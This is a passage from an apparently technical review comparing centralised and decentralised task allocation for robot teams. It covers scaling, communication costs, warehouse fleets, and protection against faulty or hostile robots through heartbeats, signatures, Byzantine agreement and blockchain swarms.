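Grimsman, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Information in Distributed Submodular Maximization*, narrowed the range. If γ is the guaranteed share, then

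1/(α* + 1) ≤ γ ≤ 1/α*.

In many networks, α* is the size of the largest set of agents with no links among them. It can be slightly larger because agents can count as fractions in the exact definition. In a ring of five agents, the largest such set has two members, but counting each agent as a half gives an α* of 2.5. For the two groups of five, α* is 2, and Grimsman and colleagues show that the guarantee is exactly 1/3.

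A team of three drones can end up with a third of the value of the best plan. Drones 1 and 2 can each search house X or another house that only that drone can reach, while drone 3 can reach only X. All three houses are equally valuable. Drones 1 and 2 don't know each other's choices and have no reason to prefer their own houses, so they may both choose X. Drone 3 must also search X, so the team searches one house instead of three.

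Grimsman and colleagues also studied how best to place a limited number of links. The best design almost always divides the agents into groups as equal in size as possible, with full information inside each group and none between them. For ten agents, 12 links guarantee a quarter of the best total, and adding more does not improve the guarantee until there are 20, which guarantee a third. The guarantee reaches one half at 44 of the 45 possible links if the missing link is between the last two agents to choose. Otherwise, it stays at a third.

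These limits are worst cases for agents that choose greedily, and a cleverer rule might do better with the same information. But the limits do reflect ordinary performance to some extent. Gharesifard and Smith simulated 50 agents that each chose one of three discs, trying to cover as much of a square as possible. Across 100 random sets of information links, the area covered had a rank correlation of 0.92 with a simple upper limit calculated from the links.

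Liu and colleagues studied how radio range affects robots that start with one task each and improve the plan by passing tasks round loops of neighbours. The robots don't relay messages to others that are out of range. If every robot can reach every other, they find the best possible plan. Otherwise, they may stop at a worse one because the loop that would improve it includes a pair that can't communicate. In simulations with 100 robots, raising the range from 20 to 30 metres brought the plan closer to the best one, but the team took longer to settle on it.

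### More travel for less computing

Comparisons between central and decentralised planning are useful only if it is clear what information each planner had. *Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems via Bipartite Graph Matching* (Ghassemi and Chowdhury, 2018) tested Dec-MATA, a method in which every robot had full information about all tasks and teammates.

Dec-MATA first groups the tasks by location, allowing a task to belong partly to several groups. It then gives each robot–task pair a weight, which is higher if the task is close to the robot and belongs strongly to its group. A matching algorithm finds the set of pairs with the highest total weight, and each robot does its task before the process repeats. All the robots make the same calculation from the same data, so they don't need to bargain.

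The central planner used Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, to plan complete routes with the least total travel. All the robots started and finished at one depot. Ghassemi and Chowdhury averaged their results over ten random layouts for each team size. The times below are in seconds, and "to match" is the time the central planner took to find a plan as good as Dec-MATA's.

| Robots | Tasks | Extra travel with Dec-MATA | Dec-MATA | Central, to match | Central, to finish |
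|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 17% | 0.01 | 0.94 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 12 | 19% | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 24 | 22% | 0.06 | 0.41 | 7.67 |
| 10 | 20 | 7% | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 60 | 29% | 0.53 | 1.40 | 6,851 |
| 4 | 80 | 26% | 0.08 | 130 | 6,005 |
| 50 | 100 | 8% | 4.44 | 4.62 | 4.63 |

Ghassemi and Chowdhury summarise this as plans that are 7 to 28 per cent worse, found 10 to 1,000 times faster. Their figures only partly support the speed claim. At equal quality, Dec-MATA was less than ten times faster in four of the seven cases, and barely faster with 50 robots. In six cases the central planner matched Dec-MATA's quality in under five seconds, a delay that hardly matters if the robots then drive for several minutes. The exception was the case with four robots and 80 tasks, where long routes gave the central planner far more combinations to search.

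The timing comparison wasn't quite fair. Gurobi used all eight of the laptop's logical processors, while Dec-MATA ran in Python and didn't use them all. Ghassemi and Chowdhury also found that a simple loop ran about 7.5 times faster in the central planner's software than in theirs, so they think the results underestimate Dec-MATA's speed advantage. But Gurobi does its work in its own compiled code, so the loop test is a poor guide to its speed.

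Dec-MATA's speed doesn't come from having several decision-makers, because every robot makes the same calculation and one computer could make it once and send out the results. The extra travel comes from choosing one task at a time instead of planning whole routes, not from decentralisation, since no robot lacked information and no two disagreed. The experiment compares a quick approximation with a slow search, and a central planner could use either. Both methods would do worse on bad links, and the results don't show which would be affected more.

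### Covering an unknown building

*On Mobile Ad Hoc Networks for Coverage of Partially Observable Worlds* (Meriaux, Wen and colleagues, December 2025) benchmarked eight methods for spreading robots through a building whose layout they didn't know. In their final positions, the robots had to have every part of the building in view of at least one of them, and they had to stay connected by lines of sight throughout. Most methods were tested in 1,500 trials, with five starting points in each of 300 computer-generated buildings. The two learned methods were tested only in the smallest buildings because larger ones needed too much computing.

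Two of the four central methods and one of the four decentralised methods always covered the whole building within the limits on time and robots. Two central methods placed robots in a regular grid, and the one with a square grid ran out of time in large buildings. One decentralised method treated robots and walls as if they repelled each other, so robots got stuck where the forces balanced. In the two learned methods, a robot sometimes stayed at the entrance and stopped others from coming in.

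Counting successes this way reflects the choice of methods as much as the effect of central planning. It is more informative to compare the two methods that Meriaux and colleagues designed themselves. CADENCE, the central method, sends each robot to a different corner where a wall juts into the open space. In DADENCE, the decentralised method, all the robots head for the same point at the edge of the explored area. They share their intended moves and cancel any that would break the network or lose sight of part of the building.

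The central planner CADENCE finished about 3,100 steps sooner on average than the decentralised DADENCE. DADENCE needed about four fewer robots at the end and 79 fewer at its peak, because its robots kept rearranging themselves while CADENCE's stayed at their corners. DADENCE took fewer steps, however, than the other central method that always succeeded.

The rules favoured the central planner because the network had to stay connected at all times, so the planner never lost contact with a robot. Meriaux and colleagues point out that the rules did not reward surviving the loss of a controller. The rules also helped DADENCE, whose robots share everything they observe. As with Dec-MATA, the benchmark mostly measures how good the planning rules are when information is plentiful. Delay, which affects large teams most, would make both designs perform worse.

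### When both sides pay for their messages

van der Horst and Noble, in *Distributed and Centralized Task Allocation*, made both designs pay for communication. They simulated 225 satellites in a square grid, each able to talk only to its immediate neighbours. Every satellite had one of five skills. There were 40 tasks, each with five parts that satellites with different skills had to do in order. Sending a short message to a neighbour used 0.01 units of energy, and handing over a task used 1 unit per hop.

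In the decentralised design, a satellite holding a task auctioned the next part of the task to others within a set number of hops. In the central design, a manager satellite regularly asked all the others for their status and assigned work based on their answers. The experimenters could make the decentralised design more robust by widening the auctions, and the central one by having the manager ask more often. Both changes used more energy.

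When no satellite failed, the central planner completed every task, while the auctions sometimes failed because their range was too short to reach a satellite with the right skill. Satellite failures gave the auctions the advantage. At a failure rate that would disable about a quarter of the satellites during the run, completing 39 of the 40 tasks took about 610 units of energy with auctions and 1,500 with the central planner. The central planner needed frequent reports to keep its map of the network up to date, while an auction used only the satellites that could still answer.

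This is a fairer test of communication than the other two, but it measures completed tasks and energy, not how close each assignment came to the best one. It also used only one central design. Another, such as a manager that received reports only when something changed, might have used much less energy.

Van der Horst and Noble estimated that the two designs would use equal energy at about 16 satellites, with the central planner using less below that number. They warn that the figure applies only to their example. Even there it is rough, because it comes from worst-case formulas. For the full network of 225 satellites, with the settings used in the comparison above, those formulas give about 1,600 units of energy for the auctions and 26,000 for the central planner. In simulation, the central planner used about one-seventeenth of the 26,000.

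## Which approach copes better with large teams?

Engineers often prefer decentralised allocation for large teams because no single machine has to do all the work. *Consensus-based Fast and Energy-Efficient Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Mahato, Saha and colleagues, 2022), for example, lists communication bottlenecks among the reasons central allocation can be impractical. As a team grows, the computing, the number of messages and the wait for a plan all increase, but at different rates. Decentralisation can reduce the computing each machine does, but it reliably reduces messages and waiting only if most robots can ignore most tasks.

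### Computing at the centre and on the robots

When each robot does one task, the Hungarian method's running time grows with the cube of the team's size, so 100 robots can take 1,000 times as long as ten. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because Gerkey and Matarić's old computer took less than a second for 300 robots. It would need up to 17 minutes for 3,000, and a current computer would need far less.

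If every robot solves the whole problem, as in DHBA, moving this calculation onto the robots doesn't speed it up, because a team of 100 does the same work 100 times.

Exact route planning gets harder much faster. For four robots, going from 10 to 20 places multiplies the number of possible plans by about four trillion. But the decentralised route-planning methods, such as Dec-MATA, don't find exact plans either.

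A fairer test has the central planner and the robots use the same approximation, such as the greedy procedure whose result CBBA matches. Work can be measured by the number of times a computer calculates what a task would add to a robot's route. With three tasks per robot, a team of 10 has 30 tasks, so a central planner starts with 300 calculations. After assigning each task, it updates the chosen robot's scores for the remaining tasks, which adds at most 29 + 28 + … + 1 = 435 calculations. A robot building its own bundle of three tasks needs 30 + 29 + 28 = 87.

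| | 10 robots, 30 tasks | 100 robots, 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Central planner | 735 | 74,850 |
| Each robot, per bundle | 87 | 897 |

The central planner's work grows about a hundredfold and each robot's about tenfold, so decentralisation helps here. But the advantage shrinks each time a robot has to rebuild its bundle of tasks. With 100 robots, it disappears after about 83 complete rebuilds, or sooner if the central computer is faster than the robots' computers.

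### Small processors and frequent interruptions

The difference between processors can be very large. In *Embedded Evaluation of Task Admission Coalescing in Decentralized Multi-Robot Systems*, Lott and Honary (2026) ran allocation software on the Jetson AGX Orin, a powerful computer for robots, and on the RP2040, a cheap microcontroller. Four simulated robots had to visit 50 places, 42 of which appeared during the mission. A robot could not start a new move while its processor was working on the allocation.

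With HIPC and a new place appearing about every three seconds, the team needed an average of 353 seconds of computing per mission on the RP2040, or 88 seconds per robot. On the Orin, the team needed only 1.7 seconds, even when places appeared twice as often.

Lott and Honary then held new places back until four had accumulated. On the RP2040, this cut computing time from 353 seconds to 142, and the average wait between a place appearing and a robot visiting it from 62 seconds to 38. On the Orin, where computing already took little time, the same rule made the average wait 28 per cent longer. These comparisons are based on only four missions, and 14 of the 96 missions planned for the RP2040 did not finish.

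Batching works badly when tasks are rare. When a new place to visit appeared about every 13 seconds, waiting for four of them added 20 to 24 seconds to the average time before a visit. A ten-second limit on the wait removed much of this delay. Batching can even increase computation, as it did in 11 of 48 comparisons on the Orin, because the robots may bargain more over a batch than over single tasks.

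A team larger than four robots would face more of the same interruptions. If the number of tasks per robot stays the same, a team of 100 gets new tasks 25 times as often as a team of four, and if every robot has to consider every new task, each has 25 times as many to consider. A central planner would receive just as many tasks, but it can batch them, as the robots can, and it doesn't have to run on a microcontroller.

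Long bundles are demanding even for fast processors. In simulations by Sao and colleagues, planning with short bundles took less than a second on a 16-core desktop computer, but planning for 50 robots with the longest bundles took 99 seconds. If that is the total for all 50 robots, each would need about two seconds on its own equally fast processor. Sao and colleagues did not test the method on the small computers that drones carry.

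### Counting messages and waiting time

To compare the traffic, suppose there are as many tasks as robots, each robot does one task, and no message gets lost. The central planner is on a robot in the middle of the team. Every robot sends the planner a report with a score for each task and gets back an order naming one task. Relays forward each message separately.

The decentralised team uses CBAA, and every robot broadcasts its list of bids and winners once per round. The table below gives a range for the number of rounds the auction takes, from the time information takes to cross the network to the guaranteed limit, which is the network's diameter times the number of tasks.

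To estimate the waiting time, assume that each radio can send or receive only one message at a time and that every message takes 0.04 seconds, whatever its length. The planner must then receive all the reports and send all the orders one after another. In each round of the auction, a robot sends one table and receives one from each neighbour, which takes as long as three messages if the robots form a line and five if they form a square grid.

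| | 10 robots in a line | 100 robots in a line | 100 robots in a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmissions, planner | 50 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Transmissions, auction | 90 to 900 | 9,900 to 990,000 | 1,800 to 180,000 |
| Numbers sent, planner | 275 | 252,500 | 50,500 |
| Numbers sent, auction | 1,800 to 18,000 | 2 to 198 million | 360,000 to 36 million |
| Waiting time, planner | 0.7 s | 8 s | 8 s |
| Waiting time, auction | 1 to 11 s | 12 s to 20 min | 4 s to 6 min |

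The planner needs fewer transmissions in every case. Even at its best, the auction sends nearly twice as many messages and about seven times as much data, because the robots repeatedly send whole tables round the network. Relays that combined the reports they received could cut the planner's transmissions further, from 50 to 18 in the line of ten, though the messages near the planner would be long.

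The auction can involve less waiting than the planner. In the grid of 100 robots, news crosses the network in 18 rounds, while the planner has to handle 198 messages. All of these pass through the four robots next to the planner, whereas in the auction every robot sends the same number. In a grid of 10,000 robots, the planner would need 13 minutes to handle its messages, but news could cross the network in 40 seconds. The 40-second figure is an underestimate, though, because each table in the auction would list 10,000 tasks and take much longer than 0.04 seconds to send.

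In practice, auctions usually settle well before the guaranteed limit, so the high figures are worst cases rather than predictions. But even the low figures show that removing the hub isn't enough to keep the amount of communication small.

### Cutting the auction's traffic

A team can send fewer messages by sharing only the bids that might win. If every robot sends every other robot its bid for every task, the amount of information grows with the number of tasks times the number of robots. Mahato and colleagues compared this approach with two methods that spread only the highest bids. In one, each robot bids on a single task at a time, and in the other it bids on its two best tasks.

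In simulations with 25 robots and up to 140 tasks, teams reached agreement much faster with one-task-at-a-time bidding or two bids per robot than when the robots shared all their bids. Bidding on one task at a time gave a poor plan. With two bids per robot, the team finished about as early as it did with all bids shared, and earlier when tasks kept arriving during the mission.

The method uses two bids partly because space in a radio packet is limited. Its protocol, Chaos, has several robots transmit at the same moment with very precise timing. Each packet includes one bit per robot to show whose information it contains. A packet with two bids has room for 824 robots. Another format that Mahato and colleagues tried holds more bids but has room for only 104 robots.

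Other methods keep the CBBA tables but send them less often. In the event-driven version by Sao and colleagues, robots broadcast only after a change. The largest saving was 52 per cent with one task per robot, 48 per cent with two, 45 per cent with three, and about 40 per cent with four to eight. Even a 52 per cent cut would leave about 475,000 broadcasts in the worst case for 100 robots in a line, because the number of rounds stays the same.

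Raja, Habibi and How instead let a robot broadcast only when it has a higher priority than its neighbours. The robots learn these priorities through trial and error, and Sao and colleagues criticise this learning for needing a lot of computing. Buckman, Choi and How replan only part of an existing CBBA allocation when a new task appears, and can limit which robots take part. Their method is more promising for large teams because the robots left out don't need to calculate or send anything.

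### Auctions that stay local

If a robot in a large square grid finds a task and auctions it only to the 12 robots within two hops, the auction takes at most 27 transmissions, whether the grid has 100 robots or 10,000. The announcement takes 5 broadcasts, one by the robot and one by each of its four neighbours. The replies take 4 + 8 × 2 = 20 transmissions, and the award takes at most 2.

A planner at the centre of the grid that already has every robot's position needs only to receive a report of the task and send an order in reply. This takes about 10 transmissions on average in a grid of 100 robots and about 100 in a grid of 10,000. The planner needs fewer transmissions than the decentralised design up to about 730 robots, and more beyond that.

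That figure depends on how the planner keeps its information up to date. With 100 robots, a planner that collects a fresh report from every robot before each decision needs 500 transmissions per task, far more than the local auction. This helps explain van der Horst and Noble's low break-even point of about 16 satellites, since their manager polled all the other satellites.

A local auction may miss a better robot three hops away. This is rarely a problem when robots and tasks are spread evenly and the main aim is to reduce travel, because the best robot is usually nearby. But if only one robot in a hundred has the right tool, the team has to search further.

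### When more links make control worse

Distant information can also arrive too late to be useful. *Can Decentralized Control Outperform Centralized?* (Ballotta, Jovanović and Schenato, 2023) studies agents that try to keep some quantity equal across the team, such as the speed of drones flying in formation. Random disturbances keep pushing these values apart, and each agent corrects itself by comparing its own value with those of its n nearest neighbours on either side. All the agents share a radio channel, so every extra link delays all the reports.

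The measure of performance is how far the agents' values vary around the team average in the long run:

J_total(n) = J_network(n) + J_latency(n).

The first part falls as agents get more information, and the second rises as that information gets older. An agent that reacts strongly to old reports overshoots, as people do when they adjust a shower that responds slowly. In the simplest version of the system, the strongest correction that keeps it stable is proportional to 1/τ, where τ is the delay.

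In a ring of 50 agents, where each agent listened to n neighbours on each side and the delay was proportional to n, the best n was 2, or four neighbours in total. If every agent listens to all the others, n is 24 and the delay is 12 times as long, so the strongest safe correction is 12 times weaker. When the delay grew more slowly, in proportion to √n, the best number of neighbours was higher.

The result therefore depends on how fast delay rises with the number of links. *The Role of Communication Delays in the Optimal Control of Spatially Invariant Systems* (Ballotta, Arbelaiz and colleagues, 2026) shows that with a fixed delay, agents may need information from further away than they would without a delay. It also cites a proof by Vanka and colleagues for a system in which robots transmit in turn and delay grows with the communication radius. In that system, all-to-all communication is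 still best in a ring, but communicating only with nearest neighbours is best in grids of two or more dimensions.

All of this concerns feedback control, which tolerates missing information better than task allocation does. A controller keeps making small corrections, and each is only slightly worse without data from a distant neighbour. In allocation, one missing bid can send two robots to the same task. However, allocation can tolerate more delay, because a two-second-old report is usually good enough for a task that takes ten minutes.

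In the 2023 paper, "centralised" means that every agent hears from every other, which takes 1,225 links for 50 agents. A planner at a hub needs only 49. The result is therefore a much weaker argument against a hub than against sending every bid to every robot over a busy channel, where it is a good argument, particularly when scores change quickly.

### Replanning a factory after a breakdown

*CASCADE: Cascaded Scoped Communication for Multi-Agent Re-planning in Disrupted Industrial Environments* (Bi, 2026) tests a method that starts locally and widens the search only when necessary. When a machine breaks down, the agent that needs its work done sends requests to a few suitable agents nearby. They reply with offers, and it drafts a new plan. If the plan meets the need without too much risk or too many changes to the old schedule, the agent confirms it. Otherwise, it contacts more agents and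 tries again. An agent that accepts work may in turn send requests to others for the materials or transport it needs.

In a simulated factory with 20 machines and 6 mobile robots, CASCADE used fewer messages and much less computing time than central replanning, though this result comes from only five trials. When no local replacement existed, the system passed the problem to a central controller or a human manager, so it was not fully decentralised.

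Bi also simulated a supply chain with 117 suppliers and customers, and removed one supplier at a time. The number of messages for central replanning came from a formula:

M = 1 + 2|V| + N_c + N_a.

Here |V| is the number of suppliers and customers, N_c is the number of parts of the network whose plans changed, and N_a is the number of parts newly brought into use. With |V| = 117, the planner needs 235 messages before it sends out any changes, even if one substitute supplier could solve the problem. Much of the central design's message count therefore comes from the assumption that the planner requests information from everyone after each disruption instead of storing earlier reports.

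CASCADE's speed advantage similarly comes from its factory agents replacing only the shortest affected part of the schedule, which a central planner could also do. Bi presents the results as support for controlling how far a search spreads, not as a ranking of methods, and notes that the tests lack a comparison with local negotiation over a fixed area. The approach should help most when a disruption spreads beyond the immediate neighbours but not through the whole network. If nearly everyone has to take part, it takes about as much work as contacting everyone from the start.

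### Warehouses with thousands of robots

The strongest evidence that central planning can cope with large teams comes from warehouses. Amazon announced its millionth robot in mid-2025, when it had robots at more than 300 sites, and *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots* (Wilkins, 2026) also puts the total at over a million. Most of the robots move goods, and only a few thousand are arms that can pick up items or packages, according to an interview with Amazon's Scott Dresser reported in 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026).

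*DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon Robotics, describes mobile robots that carry out tasks "issued by a centralized coordinator". It puts the fleet at hundreds of thousands of robots, a lower figure but still far above Gerkey and Matarić's threshold of about 200 for central assignment.

When a million robots are spread across 300 sites, no single planner has to assign tasks to all of them at once, because robots at different sites never compete for the same shelf. The average is about 3,000 robots per site. Fortune (2024) likewise reported thousands of mobile robots in one storage system at Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana.

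Assigning tasks at such a site takes little work. If each of 3,000 robots finishes a job every two minutes, 25 become free each second. The planner then has to receive 25 reports, match 25 robots to jobs and send 25 orders every second. Even Gerkey and Matarić's computer could have done the matching quickly. Position updates add traffic, but a warehouse can have many wireless access points connected by cable, so the robots don't have to relay each other's messages.

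The building also makes central planning easier. *DeepFleet* represents the floor as a map of fixed locations with permitted moves between them, and the software has each robot's position, heading, goal and load. A drone team searching a flooded town has none of these advantages. The warehouse is therefore good evidence that central planning can scale with a reliable network and a known map, but not that it would work as well without those conditions.

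Not every central system can handle so many robots. MiRFleet, software from the robot maker MiR, can manage up to 100, according to *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* (2024). Given Amazon's fleets, this seems to be a limit of MiRFleet rather than of central planning.

Keeping robots out of each other's way is a harder problem in a crowded warehouse. *DeepFleet* notes that hundreds of robots can produce congestion, deadlocks and waves of traffic. Standard route-planning methods often work well with simplified robots but struggle at large scale once the model includes realistic movement. Amazon expected its DeepFleet models to cut the fleet's travel time by 10 per cent, but its announcement doesn't explain how it got that figure.

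*DeepFleet* also provides some evidence that nearby information matters most, even under central control. It compared four models that predicted robots' movements over the next minute. The model that considered only the 30 nearest robots and nearby objects and floor markers had an average position error of 8.7 metres. A model that treated the whole floor as an image was nine times larger and had an error of 25 metres. The models also differed in design and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of local information. But it suggests that a central planner for a large fleet can also save work by considering each robot's surroundings before the rest of the floor.

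## What if a member of the team is faulty or hostile?

A robot can harm its team by breaking down, by malfunctioning without detecting it, or by sending false messages. In the running example, the auction gives task 1 to A, task 3 to B and task 2 to C, for a total of 19 points. If A breaks down on the way, the team loses the 10 points for task 1 unless a teammate notices. If A has a faulty camera, it may report the task as done when it isn't. If A bids 1,000 for every task and then does none of them, B and C may do nothing either.

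### Waiting for a silent robot

The usual way to detect a breakdown is a heartbeat, a short signal that each robot sends at regular intervals. If a robot's heartbeat stops for a set time, its teammates treat it as dead and auction its tasks again. In *Distributed Multi-AUV Coordination in Naval Mine Countermeasure Missions*, Sariel, Balch and Stack use no special signal and count any message from a robot as a sign that it works.

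Silence may also mean that only the link has failed, which is the difficulty a standby planner faces too. Suppose a robot breaks down once in 100 hours on average, while its link drops out once an hour. The outages last 20 seconds on average, and a share e^(−T/20) of them last longer than T seconds. The team's mistakes then depend on how long it waits:

| Wait before reassigning | False alarms per 100 hours | Share of alarms that are false |
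|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 37 | 97% |
| 60 s | 5 | 83% |
| 100 s | 0.7 | 40% |
| 200 s | 0.005 | 0.5% |

After a false alarm, two robots may do the same task. A longer wait prevents this but leaves a dead robot's tasks untouched for longer. No wait in the table is long enough for a drone that spends ten minutes behind a hill.

Sariel and colleagues would rather risk duplicating work than leave the mission unfinished. In their simulations, underwater vehicles surveyed an area and crawlers inspected the suspected mines. With 75 per cent of messages lost, the team still identified every mine, though it took 76 per cent longer than with perfect links. The vehicles visited each survey point 1.09 times on average, so they duplicated little work. With no messages at all, they visited each point three times, and the crawlers, which no longer received the mines' positions, identified only 13 per cent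 of them.

### Breaking robots on purpose

Dias, Zinck and colleagues, in *Robust Multirobot Coordination in Dynamic Environments*, tested failures on three real wheeled robots. In their TraderBots system, an agent acting for the human operator auctions the tasks, and the robots then resell them to one another when a sale would lower the cost.

The team had 23 places to visit, and the experimenters blocked some of the messages between robots. Each figure is an average of three runs.

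| Messages blocked | Total travel |
|---|---|
| None | 121 m |
| 20% | 140 m |
| 40% | 153 m |
| 50% | 149 m |
| 60% | 162 m |
| 80% | 151 m |
| 100% | 159 m |

Travel distance stopped rising at about 60 per cent message loss. At moderate loss, a buyer often accepted a task but its acknowledgement never reached the seller, so both robots travelled to the task. At heavier loss, most sales failed before that stage, so the robots kept their tasks from the first auction, which had already divided the work fairly well.

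In another test, the experimenters switched off a robot's laser or caused an error in its gyroscope. The robot detected the fault and sold the tasks it could no longer do, at a loss if necessary. The team travelled 140 metres and completed 22 tasks on average, compared with 21 tasks in the undisturbed runs.

The experimenters switched off one or two robots in a mission with seven places. The other robots took over the remaining places after about 100 seconds, and a robot that returned to the team could win tasks again.

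These tests do not resolve the dilemma about silence, because Dias and colleagues disabled the handling of dead robots while they blocked messages. The robots also relied on the operator's agent to reassign tasks. If that agent lost contact and a robot then died, the dead robot's tasks could remain undone. Dias and colleagues suggest giving every robot the full list of tasks, as Lott and Honary do in their simulations.

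### Putting a time limit on a claim

A robot with a weak battery may go on sending heartbeats while it makes little progress. A time limit on each claim can catch this. In *Repeated Auctions for Robust Task Execution by a Robot Team* (Nanjanath, 2010), each robot auctions its own tasks, with travel time as the bid. It auctions its remaining tasks again after finishing each one, so work can move from a delayed robot to one that is now closer. A robot that overruns its promised time by more than ten seconds must also hold a new auction. As in TraderBots, a lost acknowledgement can leave two robots with the same task.

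Nanjanath tested the method with two real robots and six or eight tasks, in five runs of each kind. The robots completed all the tasks, and the auctions took less than 1 per cent of the time. Nanjanath did not disable a robot on purpose, but in one run a robot got stuck and then moved slowly, probably because of a low battery, and still finished. The ten-second allowance looks short, since the completion time of one task had a standard deviation of 24 seconds across runs, so a robot could lose a task it was about to complete.

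A robot that has failed can't auction its own tasks, so Nanjanath's robots kept a list of all the tasks. When a robot finished its own, it waited a while and then auctioned any on the list that were still undone.

Time limits don't catch a robot that does its job badly but finishes on time. In the mine hunt, a crawler declares a suspected mine a false alarm if it detects nothing within a set time, so a crawler with a broken camera would declare every mine harmless. To discover this, a teammate has to spend time looking again. If teammates recheck one report in ten, chosen at random, the crawler will have made 22 false reports by the time their chance of catching it reaches 90 per cent.

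### How one bid can stop the whole team

The auctions described so far depend on honest bids. In CBAA, the highest bid always wins. Suppose C sends a bid of 1,000 for each of the three tasks. B receives these bids first and passes them on to A. Neither can bid higher, so both stay idle, and the team scores 0. If C had broken down before the start, A and B would still have earned 14 points.

Other methods have the same weakness if their robots resolve every conflict by comparing a single number. In GRAPE, for instance, robots keep the record with the highest count of changes, so a hostile robot could send a false record with a huge count.

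The robots can limit the damage by rejecting claims that no honest teammate would make. In this example each robot may hold only one task, so A and B can ignore all but one of C's claims. If C keeps task 1, A takes task 2 and B takes task 3, for 12 points. Capping the size of bids helps less, because C can bid exactly the maximum. A time limit would eventually free task 1, but C could claim it again unless its teammates kept a record that C had claimed it and not done it.

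Many designs assume that every robot is honest. Sariel and colleagues describe their robots as "trusted and benevolent", and Kwiatkowski (2013), in *Distributed Award Protocol*, assumes honest robots in an auction without an auctioneer. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) cites research that found that multi-robot task allocation lacks authentication and protection against hostile members. Another survey, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), recommends that designers assume by default that some robots are compromised.

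### Checking who is speaking

A robot can digitally sign each message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. B then can't alter A's bid while relaying it, and C can't bid in A's name. If an operator issues the keys, a hostile robot also can't invent extra teammates (a Sybil attack).

Signing takes little time. *Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulations with up to 100 robots, signatures and a protected log added from a few milliseconds to a few tens of milliseconds to each role change. The signature scheme, Ed25519, adds 64 bytes to a message, which can be several times the length of a bid. Qin and colleagues point out that a valid signature proves where a message came from but not that its content is true. A captured robot still has its key and can sign a false bid of 1,000.

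Robots can also use physical evidence to decide which teammates to trust. In *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust*, Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues (2026) had robots measure the directions from which radio signals arrived. Several identities that transmit from the same place are probably one machine. A single measurement is unreliable, so each robot takes a series and ignores a teammate until the evidence for trusting it is strong enough. Checking again after every measurement would normally make a false acceptance more likely, so the statistical test accounts for the repeated checks.

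Five honest robots had to agree on a direction of travel while three hostile robots posed as nine. In 35 trials, the honest robots never accepted a hostile message. With an older method, in which robots trusted teammates at first and excluded them later, the honest robots accepted about 70 hostile messages per trial and always settled on a direction outside the range of their own starting directions.

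The new method needed about 40 measurements per link before the honest robots all trusted one another. That takes four seconds at ten measurements a second, but 40 minutes if two robots meet once a minute and take one measurement each time. Until then the honest robots would bid as if they were alone, so in the running example A and B would both go to task 1.

Kaminsky and colleagues list a distributed auction among the methods they could protect, and warn that a malicious robot could outbid the others on every task. They tested their approach on a shared direction and a shared map, but not on an auction. They also assume that the set of compromised links never changes, so the method may not stop a robot that an attacker takes over after its teammates have learned to trust it.

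### Discarding extreme values

Resilient consensus protects a shared estimate by ignoring the most extreme values. Suppose five robots report wind speeds of 9, 10, 10, 11 and 100. The average is 28, but it falls to 10.3 without the highest and lowest values. To tolerate f false reports, a robot drops the f highest and the f lowest values.

Dropping extreme values doesn't suit bids, because robots have good reasons to bid differently. A's bid of 10 for task 1 is the highest because A is the best robot for the job, and dropping it would stop the auction from giving A the task. The method fits better where robots estimate the same fact, such as a survivor's position, and then run the same planner.

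Discarding extreme values also requires enough honest neighbours. A robot that drops the highest and lowest values it receives must hear from at least three teammates to have any left, and in the line A–B–C no robot has more than two neighbours. Kaminsky and colleagues note that methods of this kind fail when hostile identities form a majority, and also when two robots are alone together, because neither can tell which of them is the outlier.

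### Agreement with traitors in the team

A hostile robot can also tell different teammates different things. Computer scientists call such a member Byzantine, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan even though some of them are traitors.

Without signatures, three robots can't reach reliable agreement if one may be a traitor. Suppose A tells B that it will do task 1 and tells C that it will do task 2. B passes on to C what A told it. C now has two contradictory messages, but it would have the same two if A were honest and B had lied about A's message. A fourth robot can settle the matter, because the honest robots can compare reports and follow the majority. In general, a team of N robots can tolerate at most

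f = ⌊(N − 1)/3⌋

traitors, where the brackets mean rounding down. Four robots can tolerate one traitor and ten can tolerate three.

In a team of ten, the rule that Qin and colleagues use requires seven votes for a decision. Any two groups of seven share at least four members. At most three of these four are traitors, so at least one is honest and will not vote for two conflicting decisions. If robots could crash but never lie, six votes would be enough.

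Signatures solve the problem for three robots, since B can show C the message that A signed. If every message arrives within a known time, signed messages allow agreement however many traitors there are. If delays are unpredictable, the team can tolerate traitors only if they make up less than a third of it, even with signatures.

The votes add a lot of traffic. In a common type of protocol, every member sends its vote to every other member twice. This takes 180 messages per decision for ten robots and 19,800 for 100, not counting relayed messages.

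Byzantine agreement ensures that A and B record the same bid from C, but that bid can still be false. If C falsely bids 1,000 for task 1, A and B both record the bid and C wins. Voting also can't stop a hostile robot from blocking a doorway or ramming a teammate. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes RoboRebound, a system by Gandhi and colleagues that extends Byzantine fault tolerance to such physical attacks.

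### Swarms that share a ledger

Some robot swarms keep their records on a blockchain, a list of entries that each robot stores. Each block of entries contains a code calculated from the previous block, so nobody can alter the list unnoticed. The robots also run shared programs, called smart contracts, that apply the same rules to every robot.

In an experiment by Strobel and colleagues, robots estimated what share of a floor was white. A robot had to deposit tokens to submit an estimate and earned a reward if the estimate was close to the group's. A robot that kept submitting outliers ran out of tokens and could no longer take part.

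Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, tested that design in simulated swarms that new robots could join. The robots estimated how much of the floor was white, and the true share was 25 per cent. The filter worked when robots that always reported zero joined a healthy swarm one at a time. It failed when half of the first robots were hostile, because they pulled the group's estimate towards zero and the filter then rejected honest newcomers. Hostile robots could also exploit the published rule, which accepted estimates within 10 percentage points of the group's. By reporting values 9 points too low, they lowered the group's estimate without losing their tokens.

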